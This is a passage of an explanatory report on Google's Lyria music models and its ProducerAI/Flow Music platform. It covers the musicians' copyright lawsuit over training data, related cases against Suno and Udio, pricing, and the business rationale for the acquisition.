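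Google replies that its tools are for musicians. Roman wrote that the focus was on "enhancing human artistry", and both Roman and Forsgren point to the artists who helped shape the platform. iMagazine argues that Lyria is not for musicians, mainly because Gemini users receive a finished file and cannot edit its parts. This criticism applies less to Flow Music, where users can replace sections and separate the stems.

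A spammer can ignore the editing tools and export the first result. Other software can operate Flow Music accounts, which makes bulk production even easier. A musician may generate dozens of versions to get one good song, so the large monthly allowance does not by itself show that Google expects spam.

No published figure shows how many of Deezer's AI uploads came from Lyria, so the spam argument rests on what the tool makes possible. AI music is also only part of Deezer's fraud problem. Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud* reports that 8% of all streams on the service were fraudulent in 2025. Even if AI tracks had 3% of all streams and 85% of those were fake, the fake AI streams would be 2.55% of all streams, less than a third of the fraud. Most fraudulent streams therefore went to music that Deezer had not identified as AI-generated.

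SynthID could make Lyria a poor choice for spammers if distributors and streaming services checked for it. They could then look more closely at an account that uploaded thousands of marked songs, without penalising a singer who used one marked backing track. Neither Google nor Deezer has announced such an arrangement.

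## The dispute over what Lyria was trained on

Google has not disclosed which recordings it used to train any version of Lyria. In March 2026 a group of independent musicians sued the company, alleging that it had copied their songs without permission. Google answered that musicians who put their songs on YouTube give it a licence broad enough to cover such use.

### What Google has said

In Google's launch post for Lyria 3, Yawili and Hamed Torres wrote that the company had been "very mindful of copyright and partner agreements" while training the model. Music Business Worldwide's *Indie artists sue Google, claiming it mined music from YouTube* took this to mean that Google used music that it and YouTube had rights to, based on "terms of service, partner agreements, and applicable law". The article's quotation marks suggest that the wording came from Google, but the outlet presented the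 statement as its own understanding and named no one at the company.

That wording covers three different situations. The terms of service include the licence that people grant when they upload a video to YouTube. Partner agreements are contracts with record labels, publishers and distributors. Applicable law probably includes fair use, a US rule that allows some copying without the owner's consent. A company can claim fair use for songs it never asked permission to use, so the statement does not show how much of the music, if any, Google licensed specifically for training.

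Google DeepMind's model card adds that the developers removed duplicates and filtered the recordings for quality and safety. It does not identify the recordings or their sources, or say how many there were.

Some accounts go further and say Lyria 3.5 was trained only on licensed content, but no known statement by Google supports this. The claim would also be ambiguous, because Google argues in court that YouTube's terms are a licence. On that reading, licensed content could include almost any song a musician has uploaded there.

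Even less is known about FUZZ's training data. The startup never disclosed whose recordings it used or whether it paid for them. The musicians' lawsuit is unlikely to reveal this, because it concerns Google's own music systems and the startup trained FUZZ before Google bought the company.

### The musicians' lawsuit

Ten musicians and one band's company filed *Kogon v. Google* on 6 March 2026 in the federal court for the Northern District of Illinois. They include Sam Kogon, a New York singer-songwriter, and David Woulard, a Chicago firefighter who sings with the R&B band Attack the Sound. Stan and James Burjek are a father-and-son duo, and four others make up the Chicago band Directrix. Michael Mell is a producer in Atlanta, and Magnus Fiennes is a Los Angeles composer who scores the BBC series *Death in Paradise*. All except Kogon had already sued Suno and Udio.

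They also want to represent other independent artists in the United States, which requires the judge to certify the case as a class action. Their proposed classes exclude any work for which Google had a written licence that expressly covered training.

The *Complaint* (2026) by the musicians' law firm, Loevy & Loevy, makes 16 claims. The central claims are that Google infringed copyright by copying recordings, compositions and lyrics to train its models. The musicians also allege that Google removed artist names and other ownership details from the files, bypassed encryption on streaming services, and helped users infringe copyright. Other claims concern false endorsement, misleading advertising and the use of singers' voices.

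According to the *Joint Initial Status Report* (2026), which both sides filed in May, the musicians are asking for money and for the destruction of the training datasets. Where necessary, they also want Google to delete or modify the models' weights, the numbers set during training that determine what a model produces. Such an order could force Google to retrain or replace the model behind Flow Music.

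Much of the complaint concerns Content ID, YouTube's matching system. Rights holders supply full-length recordings with at least the title, artist and label, and the database holds more than 50 million of these files. Loevy & Loevy argue that Google therefore knew which recordings had owners and who owned them. Music In Africa quotes the lead lawyer, Ross Kimbarovsky, as saying that no other defendant in an AI copyright case "had this kind of access or this kind of knowledge" (*Independent musicians sue Google over alleged AI music copyright violations*).

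Google's knowledge could affect the damages. In the United States, a court can award up to $150,000 per work for deliberate infringement, compared with $30,000 in ordinary cases.

The lawyers also allege, "on information and belief", that Google took training music from the same infrastructure. The phrase means that the plaintiffs believe the claim but cannot yet prove it. The research papers they cite describe music videos collected from the internet and do not mention Content ID's reference files. The evidence that Google could have used Content ID to check who owned a song is much stronger than the evidence that it trained Lyria on the files.

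The firm's press release, *Independent Musicians Sue Google Over Creation and Distribution of AI Music*, alleges that Google "launders" AI tracks through Content ID, stripping them of their proper copyright details. In the complaint's detailed account, however, Google loses those details during training, when software cuts recordings into clips and converts them to tokens.

### How ProducerAI figures in the case

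ProducerAI appears in the complaint mainly as a competitor to human musicians. When the musicians sued, Lyria 3 in Gemini made 30-second clips, which suit advertisements and podcasts. Kogon and Fiennes earn part of their income by licensing music for film and television, and their lawyers argue that buyers can now get a substitute for free. ProducerAI makes full-length songs, so it also competes with ordinary releases, commissioned music and session singing.

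The lawyers also cite ProducerAI's terms at the time, which gave Google a perpetual licence to use songs made there to improve its AI. They describe a cycle in which Google copies artists' work to build a model, then uses the model's songs to build a better one. They also argue that the site gave false ownership information by showing a user's account name beside each generated track. For their privacy claim, they cite the platform's privacy notice, which stated that voice features might extract a "biometric voiceprint".

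The complaint's factual account presents ProducerAI as a product that Google launched on 24 February and leaves out its years as an independent startup. It also describes Spaces as a place to share songs, although users build instruments and effects there.

### What the dataset figures show

The complaint alleges in its first paragraph that Google copied "at least 44 million clips and 280,000 hours of music". News reports repeated the phrase, but later paragraphs of the complaint show that the two figures belong to different datasets.

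The 44 million clips come from a 2022 paper on MuLan, a Google model that learned to match music with written descriptions. MuLan does not generate music. According to Loevy & Loevy, the researchers collected about 50 million internet music videos, took 30 seconds from each and kept roughly 44 million clips after filtering:

44,000,000 × 30 seconds / 3,600 ≈ 367,000 hours

The 280,000 hours come from a 2023 paper on MusicLM, the music generator that preceded Lyria. Google trained its main parts on five million clips. Their average length was:

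280,000 × 3,600 seconds / 5,000,000 ≈ 202 seconds

That is about 3 minutes 22 seconds, a common length for a pop song. MusicLM's dataset had only about a ninth as many clips as MuLan's, but many of them were probably whole songs. The same recording could be in both datasets, so adding the two totals could count it twice.

MuLan also learned from video titles, tags, descriptions and comments, and from the titles of 171 million playlists. This text included artists' names. MusicLM used MuLan to connect a user's words with sounds, so Google could train the generator on recordings without captions.

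According to the lawyers, neither paper mentions a licence or a way for artists to consent. Research papers often leave out contracts, so Google may still have had them. But the papers show that Google was training on very large music collections by 2022 without explaining its right to use them.

The papers are much weaker evidence about Lyria 3, which came out three years after the second paper. Google could have reused the old collections, added to them or replaced them. The lawyers allege, again only "on information and belief", that Google kept the recordings and reused them for each version of Lyria. Their description of the training may not fit Lyria 3, because they describe a model that predicts tokens in order, while Lyria 3's model card describes latent diffusion.

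The Directrix releases described in the complaint begin in March 2023, two months after the MusicLM paper, and the Burjeks' releases also date from 2023 onwards. These songs almost certainly came out too late to be in either dataset, although the plaintiffs state in the complaint that their works were on YouTube when Google compiled the datasets. If Google trained on this music, it did so for a later model.

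The size of the datasets still makes the musicians' suspicion reasonable. Suppose that Google collected one in ten of all songs on YouTube at random. An artist with 20 songs there would have the following chance of at least one being included:

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

The one-in-ten share is invented, and Google may have selected music by quality or popularity. But an artist with many songs could easily be in such a collection without being well known.

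The lawyers also compare Lyria 3 with Magenta RealTime, which Google trained on about 190,000 hours of mostly instrumental stock music. They argue that Lyria 3's better sound and realistic singing must come from copyrighted recordings. This does not follow, because Magenta RealTime is a smaller model built to play live, and its stock music was probably copyrighted too, though licensed. Google could also have licensed recordings with singing. The comparison mainly shows that Google can describe its training data when it chooses to.

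More direct evidence comes from a January 2024 Billboard report that the lawyers cite. Four anonymous sources told the magazine that Google had trained a music model on major-label recordings and asked the labels for permission afterwards. If the sources were right, Google had used music without a specific deal at least once. But the report is two years older than Lyria 3, and Google may have reached agreements with the labels in the meantime. Complete Music Update, a music trade publication, points out that deals with the major labels would not cover all the independent artists in the data.

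### Google's main defence: the YouTube licence

On 8 June, Google asked the court to dismiss the whole case. At this stage, a judge generally treats the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true and decides whether they would amount to a valid claim, so Google does not have to reveal whether it trained on the musicians' songs. In its supporting brief, Google (2026) calls the allegation an "unsupported hypothesis" but neither confirms nor denies it.

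The company's main argument is that the musicians accepted YouTube's terms of service. The 2019 version lets YouTube use uploaded content worldwide without paying royalties, including by reproducing it and making derivative works. YouTube can also pass these rights on to others. The licence also covers YouTube's "Affiliates", which the terms define as the other companies in Alphabet, Google's parent group.

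Both sides accept that Google provides YouTube, but they disagree about which uses the licence permits. According to MLex's *Musicians defend US claims against Google over YouTube uploads* (2026), the musicians argue that it covers only use "in connection with the service". That would include hosting a song, recommending it and placing advertisements beside it, but not building a competing music generator.

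Google can point to broader language in the 2008 and 2012 versions of the terms, which also permit use in connection with the "business" of YouTube and its affiliates. Google argues that the 2019 version is essentially the same. Making Lyria is part of Google's business. According to MLex's *Google files reply for dismissing musicians' US copyright claims over YouTube uploads* (2026), the company replied in July that the musicians' narrower reading is incompatible with the plain terms.

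But if "business" has no limit, Google could put any uploaded song in a television advertisement for its phones without paying the artist. Kimbarovsky told reporters that Google would need a licence to use a song in an advertisement or a film. The judge may look for a reading of "business" that gives the word some meaning without permitting every use. Google cites a 2022 New York decision that dismissed copyright claims under the same licence, but that case was not about training AI.

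The licence is especially important because it is the only argument in Google's motion against the central claim of the musicians who had registered their copyrights, which is that Google copied songs for training. If the judge rejects the licence argument or decides that it needs more evidence, that claim should survive. The motion does not argue fair use, as Complete Music Update's *Google says any music uploaded to YouTube is fair game* also noted, but Google listed it in the May status report as a defence it expected to raise.

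### Who uploaded the song?

The licence defence is strongest against a singer who wrote and recorded a song alone and uploaded it to their own channel. The singer owned all the rights and accepted the terms, so only the scope of the licence is in dispute. If the judge accepts Google's reading of the licence, the singer loses the claim over training even if Google trained Lyria on the song. If the judge accepts the musicians' reading, Google would need another defence, most likely fair use.

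Now suppose a fan copied the song from a CD and uploaded it without asking. The fan accepted YouTube's terms but could not license the singer's rights, and the singer had not agreed to anything. Google could not rely on the fan's upload for permission, although it might have a licence if the singer had also uploaded the song.

A collection of tens of millions of music videos could contain many unauthorised uploads. Google could have used Content ID to find some of them, but it has not said whether it checked its training data this way.

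Other uploads fall between these two cases. A singer who posts a cover may own the recording but not the composition, and can license only the recording. Directrix sends its music to YouTube through a distributor, EmuBands. Whether the band licensed its songs for training could depend on its contract with EmuBands and on EmuBands' contract with YouTube, rather than on the terms people accept when they open an account.

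Google states in its brief that the plaintiffs uploaded their audio files "directly", but the complaint passages it cites include the one about EmuBands. In the complaint, the plaintiffs do not list YouTube among the services that carry Mell's music, though they state more generally that all their works are on YouTube.

The musicians dispute the facts as well as the scope of the licence. According to MLex, they contest whether they personally uploaded the works, accepted the version of the terms that Google relies on, or had authority to bind every rights owner. Twelve days before Google filed its motion, both sides stated in the *Joint Initial Status Report* that one of the main factual issues was whether any plaintiff had uploaded music and accepted the terms. A judge would not normally resolve such a dispute on a motion to dismiss, so the licence could defeat some musicians' claims later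 without ending the case now.

### Google's other objections

Google's remaining arguments concern particular claims and plaintiffs. Mell and the members of Directrix sued before the Copyright Office had registered their works. Google cites a 2019 Supreme Court decision that owners must normally wait for registration before suing. This objection is strong, but it may only delay their claims, which they could try to bring again after registration.

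Google also argues that the musicians lack standing to sue over missing ownership details and bypassed access controls. Standing requires a concrete injury caused by the alleged wrong. Google notes that the musicians identify no infringing song from Lyria and no sale they lost. The musicians allege a wider injury, that free AI music pushes down the fees they can charge. But this harm comes from competition with Lyria, and it would be much the same if Google had left every artist's name in the training files.

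Google argues that it had no access controls to bypass because the musicians had given it their files through YouTube. This argument does not address the part of the allegation that covers recordings from services such as Spotify and Apple Music. The musicians have not shown that Google took anything from those services.

In October, a California judge let similar claims proceed against ByteDance, TikTok's owner. Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit* reported that video creators had plausibly alleged both harm and the bypassing of some of YouTube's protections. The decision may encourage the musicians, but it does not bind the Illinois court, and ByteDance, unlike Google, does not run YouTube or hold the licence that uploaders grant it.

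On 25 March, 19 days after the musicians sued, the Supreme Court's ruling in *Cox v. Sony* made it harder for them to win their claim that Google contributed to infringement by Lyria's users. The case was about an internet provider whose customers pirated music. The Court held that a service provider is liable for a user's infringement only if it intended the service for that purpose, which a plaintiff can show by proving that the provider encouraged infringement or tailored the service to it.

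Google argues that the complaint describes neither. The musicians point out that Lyria accepts prompts naming artists and that Google admits its filters might fail. But knowing that some users may get around a filter falls well short of encouraging them to. The complaint also gives no example of an infringing song, which weakens the related claim that Google profited from infringement it could have stopped.

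Google adds that copyright in a recording does not prevent someone from making a new recording that sounds like it. An imitation of a singer's voice is therefore usually not a copy of the singer's record, though it could still infringe the copyright in the melody or lyrics. The musicians may do better by arguing that Google itself infringes when Lyria generates a song, because Google's model makes the music, whereas Cox only carried its customers' data.

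The false endorsement claim looks like one of the musicians' weakest. They must show that listeners are likely to think the musicians approved a Lyria song. Google replies that the plaintiffs are too little known for listeners to recognise their voices, and that they give no example of anyone being confused. The complaint cites the original Dream Track, which let YouTube creators generate vocals modelled on nine stars, including Charli XCX and John Legend. Loevy & Loevy argue that it led people to connect Google's AI music with real artists. But those stars had agreed to take part, and none of them is suing.

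The false advertising claim concerns Google's statements that it had a right to use its training music and that it designed Lyria for original expression. Google argues in its brief that the musicians have not shown how these statements caused them to lose work. The brief offers no evidence that the statements are true.

The voiceprint claim rests on an Illinois privacy law that requires companies to get written permission before collecting certain biometric data. Loevy & Loevy argue that Google could not have taught Lyria to sing realistically without representing individual singers' voices numerically. Google replies that a voiceprint must be able to identify a person, like a fingerprint, and that the complaint does not point to any stage of training that produced one. A model can learn from thousands of people what breathy or gravelly singing sounds like without keeping a separate record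 of each person.

Google's comparison with Magenta RealTime is less convincing. The company argues that anyone can inspect that model and that the musicians found no voiceprints in it. But Google trained it mostly on instrumental music, so the lack of voiceprints in it is little evidence about a model that generates vocals.

Google points out that ProducerAI's privacy notice applies to recordings that users upload to the platform. The notice is more relevant to a singer who uploads a vocal to Flow Music than to one whose song was on YouTube, so it does not settle the dispute for the musicians either.

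Google concedes that the YouTube licence does not provide the separate written permission that the Illinois law requires. It argues that federal copyright law overrides the Illinois claim and nearly all the other state claims.

### Where the case stands

Google's reply, which MLex reported on 23 July, is the latest known filing, and no ruling has been reported since. Judge Sunil Harjani is hearing the case. In 2024 he dismissed a claim that X had collected biometric data from users' photos, because the plaintiff had not shown that X's software scanned faces. Google relies on that decision in its voiceprint argument.

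The musicians could learn what was in the training data through discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents. In May, Google said it would ask to postpone discovery until the judge had ruled on its motion, and the musicians said they would oppose this. The two sides had held no settlement talks by then. They estimated that a trial would take 80 to 120 hours.

When ruling on dismissal, the judge would assume that Google used the musicians' songs as training data, so dismissing the case would not show that Google left them out. A ruling for the musicians at this stage would let them look for evidence, without deciding whether Google infringed their copyrights.

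### The Munich judgment against Suno

A German court has already ruled on some of these issues in a case against Suno brought by GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters and publishers. On 31 July 2026, the Munich Regional Court found Suno liable over songs its model had memorised and over infringing output, Constantin reported.

A model has memorised a song when it retains enough of it to reproduce a recognisable part. This can create two separate copyright problems, one from the copy inside the model and another from the copy in the music a user receives. The Munich judgment also covered training that Suno had done entirely in the United States.

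The judgment does not bind Google and is not evidence that Lyria has memorised anything. A claimant would have to show that Lyria reproduced protected songs, which the Illinois musicians have not done. But training Lyria outside Europe would not necessarily keep a similar case out of a German court.

Google's filters reduce part of this risk by making a user less likely to receive a copy, but they do not remove a memorised song from the model. If a court treats the memorised song as an infringing copy in its own right, blocking the output would not be a complete defence.

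The YouTube licence may also be less useful to Google in Germany. Songwriters who join GEMA generally assign it the exclusive right to license their work, so a member who uploads a song may be unable to license the composition to YouTube.

### The labels' cases against Suno and Udio

The major record companies sued Suno in Boston and Udio in New York in June 2024, accusing both of training on their recordings without permission. Suno and Udio later made separate settlements, though accounts sometimes treat them as one.

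Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, and the two agreed to build a licensed music platform. Warner later settled with Udio too, according to Music Business Worldwide. Warner also settled with Suno in November 2025, in a deal that Universal and Sony did not join.

Sony was still suing an AI music company in New York in July 2026. Law360's *Sony Lobs Another Copyright Suit Against AI Music Generator* reported that Sony had filed a second case after a judge refused to let it expand the first. Sony accused the company of copying thousands of recordings for training. The defendant is probably Udio, since the labels sued Suno in Boston.

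The musicians suing Google emphasize Udio because four core contributors to the first Lyria left Google DeepMind and founded it. Loevy & Loevy argue that Google saw its former researchers being sued and released Lyria 2 anyway. This suggests that Google knew of the legal risk, but it does not show that Lyria and Udio were trained on the same recordings. Udio's settlements are also not court findings that its training was illegal.

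The settlements could still affect a fair use defence. US courts consider whether copying harms the market for a work, and the deals are evidence that record companies can sell licences for AI music. Google could argue that a deal made to end a lawsuit does not prove the law required a licence.

A ruling that Suno's or Udio's training was fair use would help Google, especially if the court found that learning from a recording differs fundamentally from selling copies of it. That ruling would not decide whether Google could use files that musicians had supplied for another purpose. A ruling against either company would weaken Google's fair use argument but not its YouTube licence argument, because neither Suno nor Udio has such a licence.

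Complete Music Update suggests that Google might gain an advantage over startups if courts required licences for training. Google already has contracts with the music industry and a system for identifying who owns a recording. But new licences would not necessarily cover past copying. If the Illinois case became a class action and Google lost, it could owe damages to a very large number of independent artists.

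## What Google gained, and how the business compares with its rivals

Google's announcements don't explain why it bought ProducerAI instead of building something similar. Google may have wanted the team, the product or a quick way to compete with Suno, the best-known AI music service. It probably didn't buy the startup for its song models, since Google had just released Lyria 3 and moved the platform to that model straight away.

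### The team

The startup's staff, possibly only 13 people, had the unusual experience of training several versions of a full-song model and building a platform around them. Google needed people with that experience because four core contributors to the first Lyria had left to found Udio. After the sale, some of ProducerAI's staff appeared to join DeepMind, which develops Lyria, while others went to Labs.

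Google has not said what the DeepMind group works on. Lyria 3.5 came out five months after the sale, so former ProducerAI staff could have contributed to it, but there is no public evidence that they did.

Google could also have hired key people without buying the company, as it had recently done with Hume AI through a licensing deal. Music Business Worldwide mentions both deals as examples of Google's pursuit of AI deals. In a licensing deal like Hume AI's, the larger company typically pays to use the startup's technology and hires the staff it wants, while the startup continues with its remaining employees and customers. Google bought all of ProducerAI, including the platform, which suggests it wanted more than the staff. But the team was so small that buying everything may have been easier.

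### The product

Google's later decisions fit this explanation best. A company that buys a startup only for its staff often closes the product, but Google kept ProducerAI open and ended the waiting list. By April, Google's help page for its AI Plus subscription included ProducerAI. Google then renamed the platform, released an iPhone app for it and kept adding tools into the autumn.

Google also changed the order in which it released its music models. Lyria 3 appeared in the Gemini app first and reached ProducerAI six days later. Lyria 3.5 went to the music platform first, on 29 July, according to *Google's Lyria 3.5 sets the tempo for 'creative control' in Flow Music* (Diaz, 2026). Android Authority's *Gemini hands Lyria 3.5 the mic* (2026) reported that the model was available nowhere else at the time. The Gemini app received it on 4 September, 37 days later.

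That head start may mean Google sees Flow Music as its main product for serious music-making. In its September post, Google describes Flow Music's users as "artists and AI creatives", while its ideas for Gemini include ringtones and birthday tracks. But a smaller service is also a convenient place to test a new model before releasing it to hundreds of millions of people.

With ProducerAI, Google gained a product that musicians had helped to shape and seven months of experience with how people make songs by talking to an agent. Google already had the Music AI Sandbox for professionals and MusicFX DJ for live music, and could have built a music platform itself.

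### An answer to Suno

Competition from Suno may explain why Google was in a hurry. Suno had raised $250 million in November 2025 at a $2.45 billion valuation. Music Business Worldwide called ProducerAI a "Suno challenger", though a comparatively small one. When Google announced the deal, Lyria in the Gemini app could make only 30-second clips, so ProducerAI immediately gave Google a product that let people make and edit whole songs.

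There is little sign that the acquisition slowed Suno down. Investors valued Suno at $5.4 billion in June 2026, four months after the sale, and in November its v6 model still led Google's Lyria 3.5 in blind listening votes. The valuation reflects investors' expectations, so it does not show whether any of Suno's customers left for Flow Music.

The product is therefore the most convincing reason for the purchase, and competition from Suno is a plausible reason for Google to buy a product instead of building one. The team was valuable either way, because Google needed people to keep developing the platform. These are inferences from what Google did, and it may have had other motives.

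### Plans and credits

Flow Music sells credits, which users spend on making songs. Free users receive a daily top-up, and paying users also get a monthly allowance.

Google's help pages list the credits in each plan but not the prices. *Producer.ai*, a listing on the software directory Tools.us.org, gives the prices for yearly billing shown on Flow Music's site on 5 November 2026. RGB.ir found the same prices there in August. The prices for monthly billing come from *FlowMusic API v1*, which dates from June, and are consistent with the 25% discount that RGB.ir saw advertised for yearly billing.

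| Plan | Monthly price, billed yearly | Monthly price, billed monthly | Credits a month | Cost per 1,000 credits, billed yearly | Subscription that includes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | $0 | Daily top-up only | – | – |
| Starter | $6 | $8 | 3,000 | $2.00 | Google AI Plus |
| Plus | $18 | $24 | 10,000 | $1.80 | Google AI Pro |
| Member | $48 | $64 | 30,000 | $1.60 | Google AI Ultra |

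Google estimates that the Starter plan covers about 600 songs a month, which works out to 5 credits per song, or one cent at the yearly rate. A song costs 0.9 cents on the Plus plan and 0.8 cents on the Member plan. *FlowMusic API v1* also gives a charge of about 5 credits, but for a request that returns up to two clips. Google probably counts each pair as one song, so a user who keeps both clips pays about half a cent for each.

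These are the lowest possible costs, because unused monthly credits do not roll over. A Starter subscriber who makes only 50 songs a month pays 12 cents for each. A finished song can also take many attempts. One that takes 20 versions and sections, at 5 credits each, uses 100 credits, so the Starter plan covers 30 such songs a month at 20 cents each.

The larger plans also let users generate more songs at once, with up to 8 on Starter, 12 on Plus and 16 on Member, compared with 2 on the free plan. Google also gives Member subscribers a private channel on the chat service Discord, access to events, and early access to new features.

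### Music as part of a larger subscription

Anyone who pays for one of Google's AI subscriptions gets a Flow Music plan at no extra cost. Flow Music's Plus plan costs $24 a month without a yearly commitment. For someone who wants it for a single month, Google's AI Pro subscription is cheaper if it still costs the $19.99 a month listed on an older Google page. AI Pro also includes at least 5 terabytes of storage and higher limits on Google's other AI tools.

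Google split AI Ultra, its most expensive plan, into versions at $100 and $200 a month in May, according to TechCabal's *Google's new AI subscription plans explained*. Google's help page on credits for its video studio also names both versions. The $100 version costs $36 a month more than Flow Music's Member plan on monthly billing, so it makes sense only for someone who would use Ultra's other benefits.

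Bundling makes it hard to tell how much money Flow Music earns. If someone pays $19.99 and uses Gemini, online storage and the music platform, no part of the payment is clearly for music. Some people may also keep their subscriptions because of Flow Music, and a count of people who buy it separately would not reflect that income.

### Selling Lyria to developers

Google also sells Lyria to companies that build their own products. Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs* (2026), a log of changes to Google's developer documentation, recorded a price of $0.08 per full song for Lyria 3.5 on 4 September, with no free allowance. *Lyria 3 Clip Preview*, a page on the AI model marketplace OpenRouter, lists 30-second clips at $0.04 each, half the price of a full song.

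The API price is eight times the lowest cost of a song on the Starter plan. A developer would pay $48 for 600 songs, while a Starter subscriber pays $6. But the subscriber pays the $6 even in a month without music, and the developer pays only for songs requested. The two would spend the same on 75 songs:

$6 / $0.08 = 75

Google can keep the subscription price low partly because many subscribers won't use all their credits. Neither price shows how much it costs Google to generate a song.

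Businesses may find even the higher price very cheap. PPC Land, a news site about online advertising, compares generated music with a $200 stock music track for a 15-second social media video. The same $200 buys 2,500 Lyria songs at 8 cents each. Typeface, which makes marketing software, added a Lyria soundtrack generator to its video tool in July.

Advertisers also have a legal reason to consider generated music. In August, Sony Music filed a claim against the supermarket company Kroger for $58.8 million, $150,000 for each of 392 songs in its social media posts. A company that generates a song does not need to license an existing recording in the same way. But it takes on a different uncertainty, because the courts have not settled whether Google was legally allowed to train Lyria on the music it used.

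### Suno's larger business

Suno had more than 2 million paying subscribers and over $300 million in annual recurring revenue as of February 2026, according to Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG*. Annual recurring revenue is what current subscriptions would bring in over a year if nothing changed. Dividing it by the number of subscribers gives a rough average:

$300 million / 2 million / 12 months = $12.50 a month

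The result is approximate because both numbers are minimums and may not be from the same date. In June, Suno's Pro plan cost $8 a month with yearly billing, or $10 without, according to Suno's *Start making music for free*. The higher average suggests that many customers buy a more expensive plan or extra credits.

Suno's Pro plan covers up to 500 songs a month, so each song costs at least 1.6 cents, compared with 1 cent on Flow Music's Starter plan. Suno's free plan allows ten songs a day but does not include stem separation. RGB.ir noted that Flow Music offers downloads and stems on every plan, including the free one. At these prices, most people are likely to care more about how good the songs sound than about the difference in cost.

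Suno's v6 models are the company's first under its partnerships with the music industry. Jack Brody, Suno's chief product officer, told Axios that the company built v6 from scratch and trained it on licensed music from Warner and on data from Suno's users. Suno is adding music from the record company BMG and from participating artists at the distributors Believe and TuneCore. Brody said the agreements share revenue with rights holders, but he would not disclose the terms.

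Suno has licences for v6, but it also developed the model using technical lessons and information about listeners' preferences from earlier models, which it is retiring. The major labels accused Suno of training those models on their recordings without permission.

It also plans services that artists can choose to join and be paid for. The singer-songwriter Ali Gatie already lets fans change the lyrics and production of his music on Suno, and uses the service to turn rough ideas into demos. Others in the music business remain hostile. In a February open letter headed "Say No to Suno", a coalition of artists' representatives accused the company of flooding streaming services with AI music and reducing what legitimate artists earn.

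### Udio and ElevenLabs

Udio has accepted tighter limits in exchange for licences. It agreed to build a "walled garden" with Universal, meaning a platform whose songs stay on it. PPC Land reports that an artist coalition challenged the arrangement in November 2025 over its lack of transparency. RGB.ir found no way to download songs from Udio in August. Keeping songs on the service protects labels from a flood of new releases, but it makes Udio unsuitable for musicians who want to put their songs on Spotify, which gives Flow Music an advantage with those users.

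ElevenLabs is best known for synthetic speech. It launched a music generator, Eleven Music, in August 2025 after making licensing agreements with Merlin, which represents independent labels, and the music publisher Kobalt. It now sells both speech and music, much as Google offers subscribers music with other AI tools. The company's total value therefore indicates little about what a music platform is worth.

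### Why Suno's valuation does not give a price for ProducerAI

Investors often estimate what a young company is worth by multiplying its revenue by a number based on similar companies:

value = annual revenue × multiple

Suno reported $200 million in annual revenue when investors valued it at $2.45 billion, about 12 times that figure. Its June valuation was 18 times the $300 million it had reached by February. The multiple based on June revenue was probably lower, because revenue had most likely grown since February.

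ProducerAI's revenue is unknown, so these multiples can't be used to estimate its value. They would suggest $12 million to $18 million if annual revenue were $1 million, and $60 million to $90 million if it were $5 million, but both revenue figures are hypothetical.

Even ProducerAI's true revenue would not be enough to work out what Google paid. Suno was growing quickly and had many paying customers, while ProducerAI still had a waiting list, so investors might have valued it at a much lower multiple of revenue. Google may have paid more than the revenue justified to get the staff or save a year of development, or less because it did not plan to use FUZZ or was worried about claims over the model's training data. Suno's valuations also come from investors who bought part of the company, often with special rights that ordinary shares do not have, so they are not directly comparable to the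 price of a whole company.

### What Google can offer that a startup cannot

When Google announced the deal, Forsgren said the team had only begun to explore what the models could do "once we harness everything that Google brings to the table". The largest resource Google brings is its existing audience. PPC Land reports that the Gemini app had 950 million monthly users in the second quarter of 2026, up from 750 million in the last quarter of 2025. Flow Music would match Suno's 2 million subscribers if about one in 475 of Gemini's monthly users paid for it.

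Gemini may also take customers away from Flow Music. Since September, anyone with the Gemini app has been able to make a full song with Lyria 3.5, so a person who only wants a birthday song has little reason to pay for another service. Flow Music has to earn its money from people who want to edit the song, make many versions or build their own instruments.

Google can also offer generated music through YouTube. Since July, creators in some countries have been able to use YouTube's Dream Track tool for image posts as well as short videos. YouTube offers this music next to licensed songs and a royalty-free library, so creators can choose a generated track without visiting a separate website. Google Vids, the company's video editor for workplaces, also includes Lyria.

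Google runs its own data centres and designs its own AI chips, which should make it easier to offer free songs or absorb losses while the platform grows. A startup usually has to rent much of its computing power and persuade investors to pay for it. YouTube has contracts with labels and publishers, so Google already has contacts to negotiate with, though these contracts do not necessarily cover AI training.

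So far, Suno has built a large business without any of these advantages. No comparable figures for Flow Music's subscribers or revenue are public, so it is unclear how well Google has used its resources to sell the platform.

### The partnership with Believe and TuneCore

In May 2026, Believe agreed to offer Google's Flow Music to its own artists and to TuneCore's. TuneCore customers can claim bonus credits through a banner on the page where they manage their releases. The deal gives Google a more direct way to reach working musicians, who are more likely to need Flow Music's editing tools than most Gemini users are.

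Believe and TuneCore also choose the artists and producers who meet Flow Music's developers every week, and might favour people who already like AI tools. Forsgren wrote that these "ambassadors" would have a chance to influence the platform. The announcement doesn't quote any musicians or give examples of changes they requested, so it is weak evidence of how artists felt about the partnership.

The agreement initially gave Google an advantage over Suno. In April, Believe had blocked the distribution of songs made with Suno, so TuneCore customers who wanted to release AI-assisted music had a good reason to choose Flow Music. Believe later reversed its position and became a Suno partner, which removed much of that advantage.

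Musicians who partner with Suno can let it add their recordings to its models, and Suno's industry agreements include a share of revenue. Google offers artists software and a chance to give feedback, but its announcement does not mention payment for music used in training. Artists who want to earn money from AI training may therefore prefer Suno's arrangement, though either service can help with writing or production.

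### Questions for competition authorities

ProducerAI was a small company in a market that Suno led, so the purchase removed only a minor independent competitor. A competition authority might be more concerned about what Google could do next. Google can give songs away in Gemini and include Flow Music in a subscription with storage and video benefits, which a company that sells only music software would struggle to match. The bundle also saves customers money, so an authority would need evidence that it was likely to drive rivals out or leave people with worse choices later.

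In the United States, companies generally have to notify the antitrust agencies before completing an acquisition above a certain value, unless an exemption applies. The agencies keep these filings confidential. Google did not disclose what it paid for ProducerAI, so outsiders cannot tell whether the deal was large enough to require a filing.

The Hume AI deal was a licensing and hiring deal, which can leave a startup legally independent even when its most important people have moved to the larger company. Authorities then have to decide whether the arrangement is really a merger. That question does not arise with ProducerAI, because Google bought the company openly.
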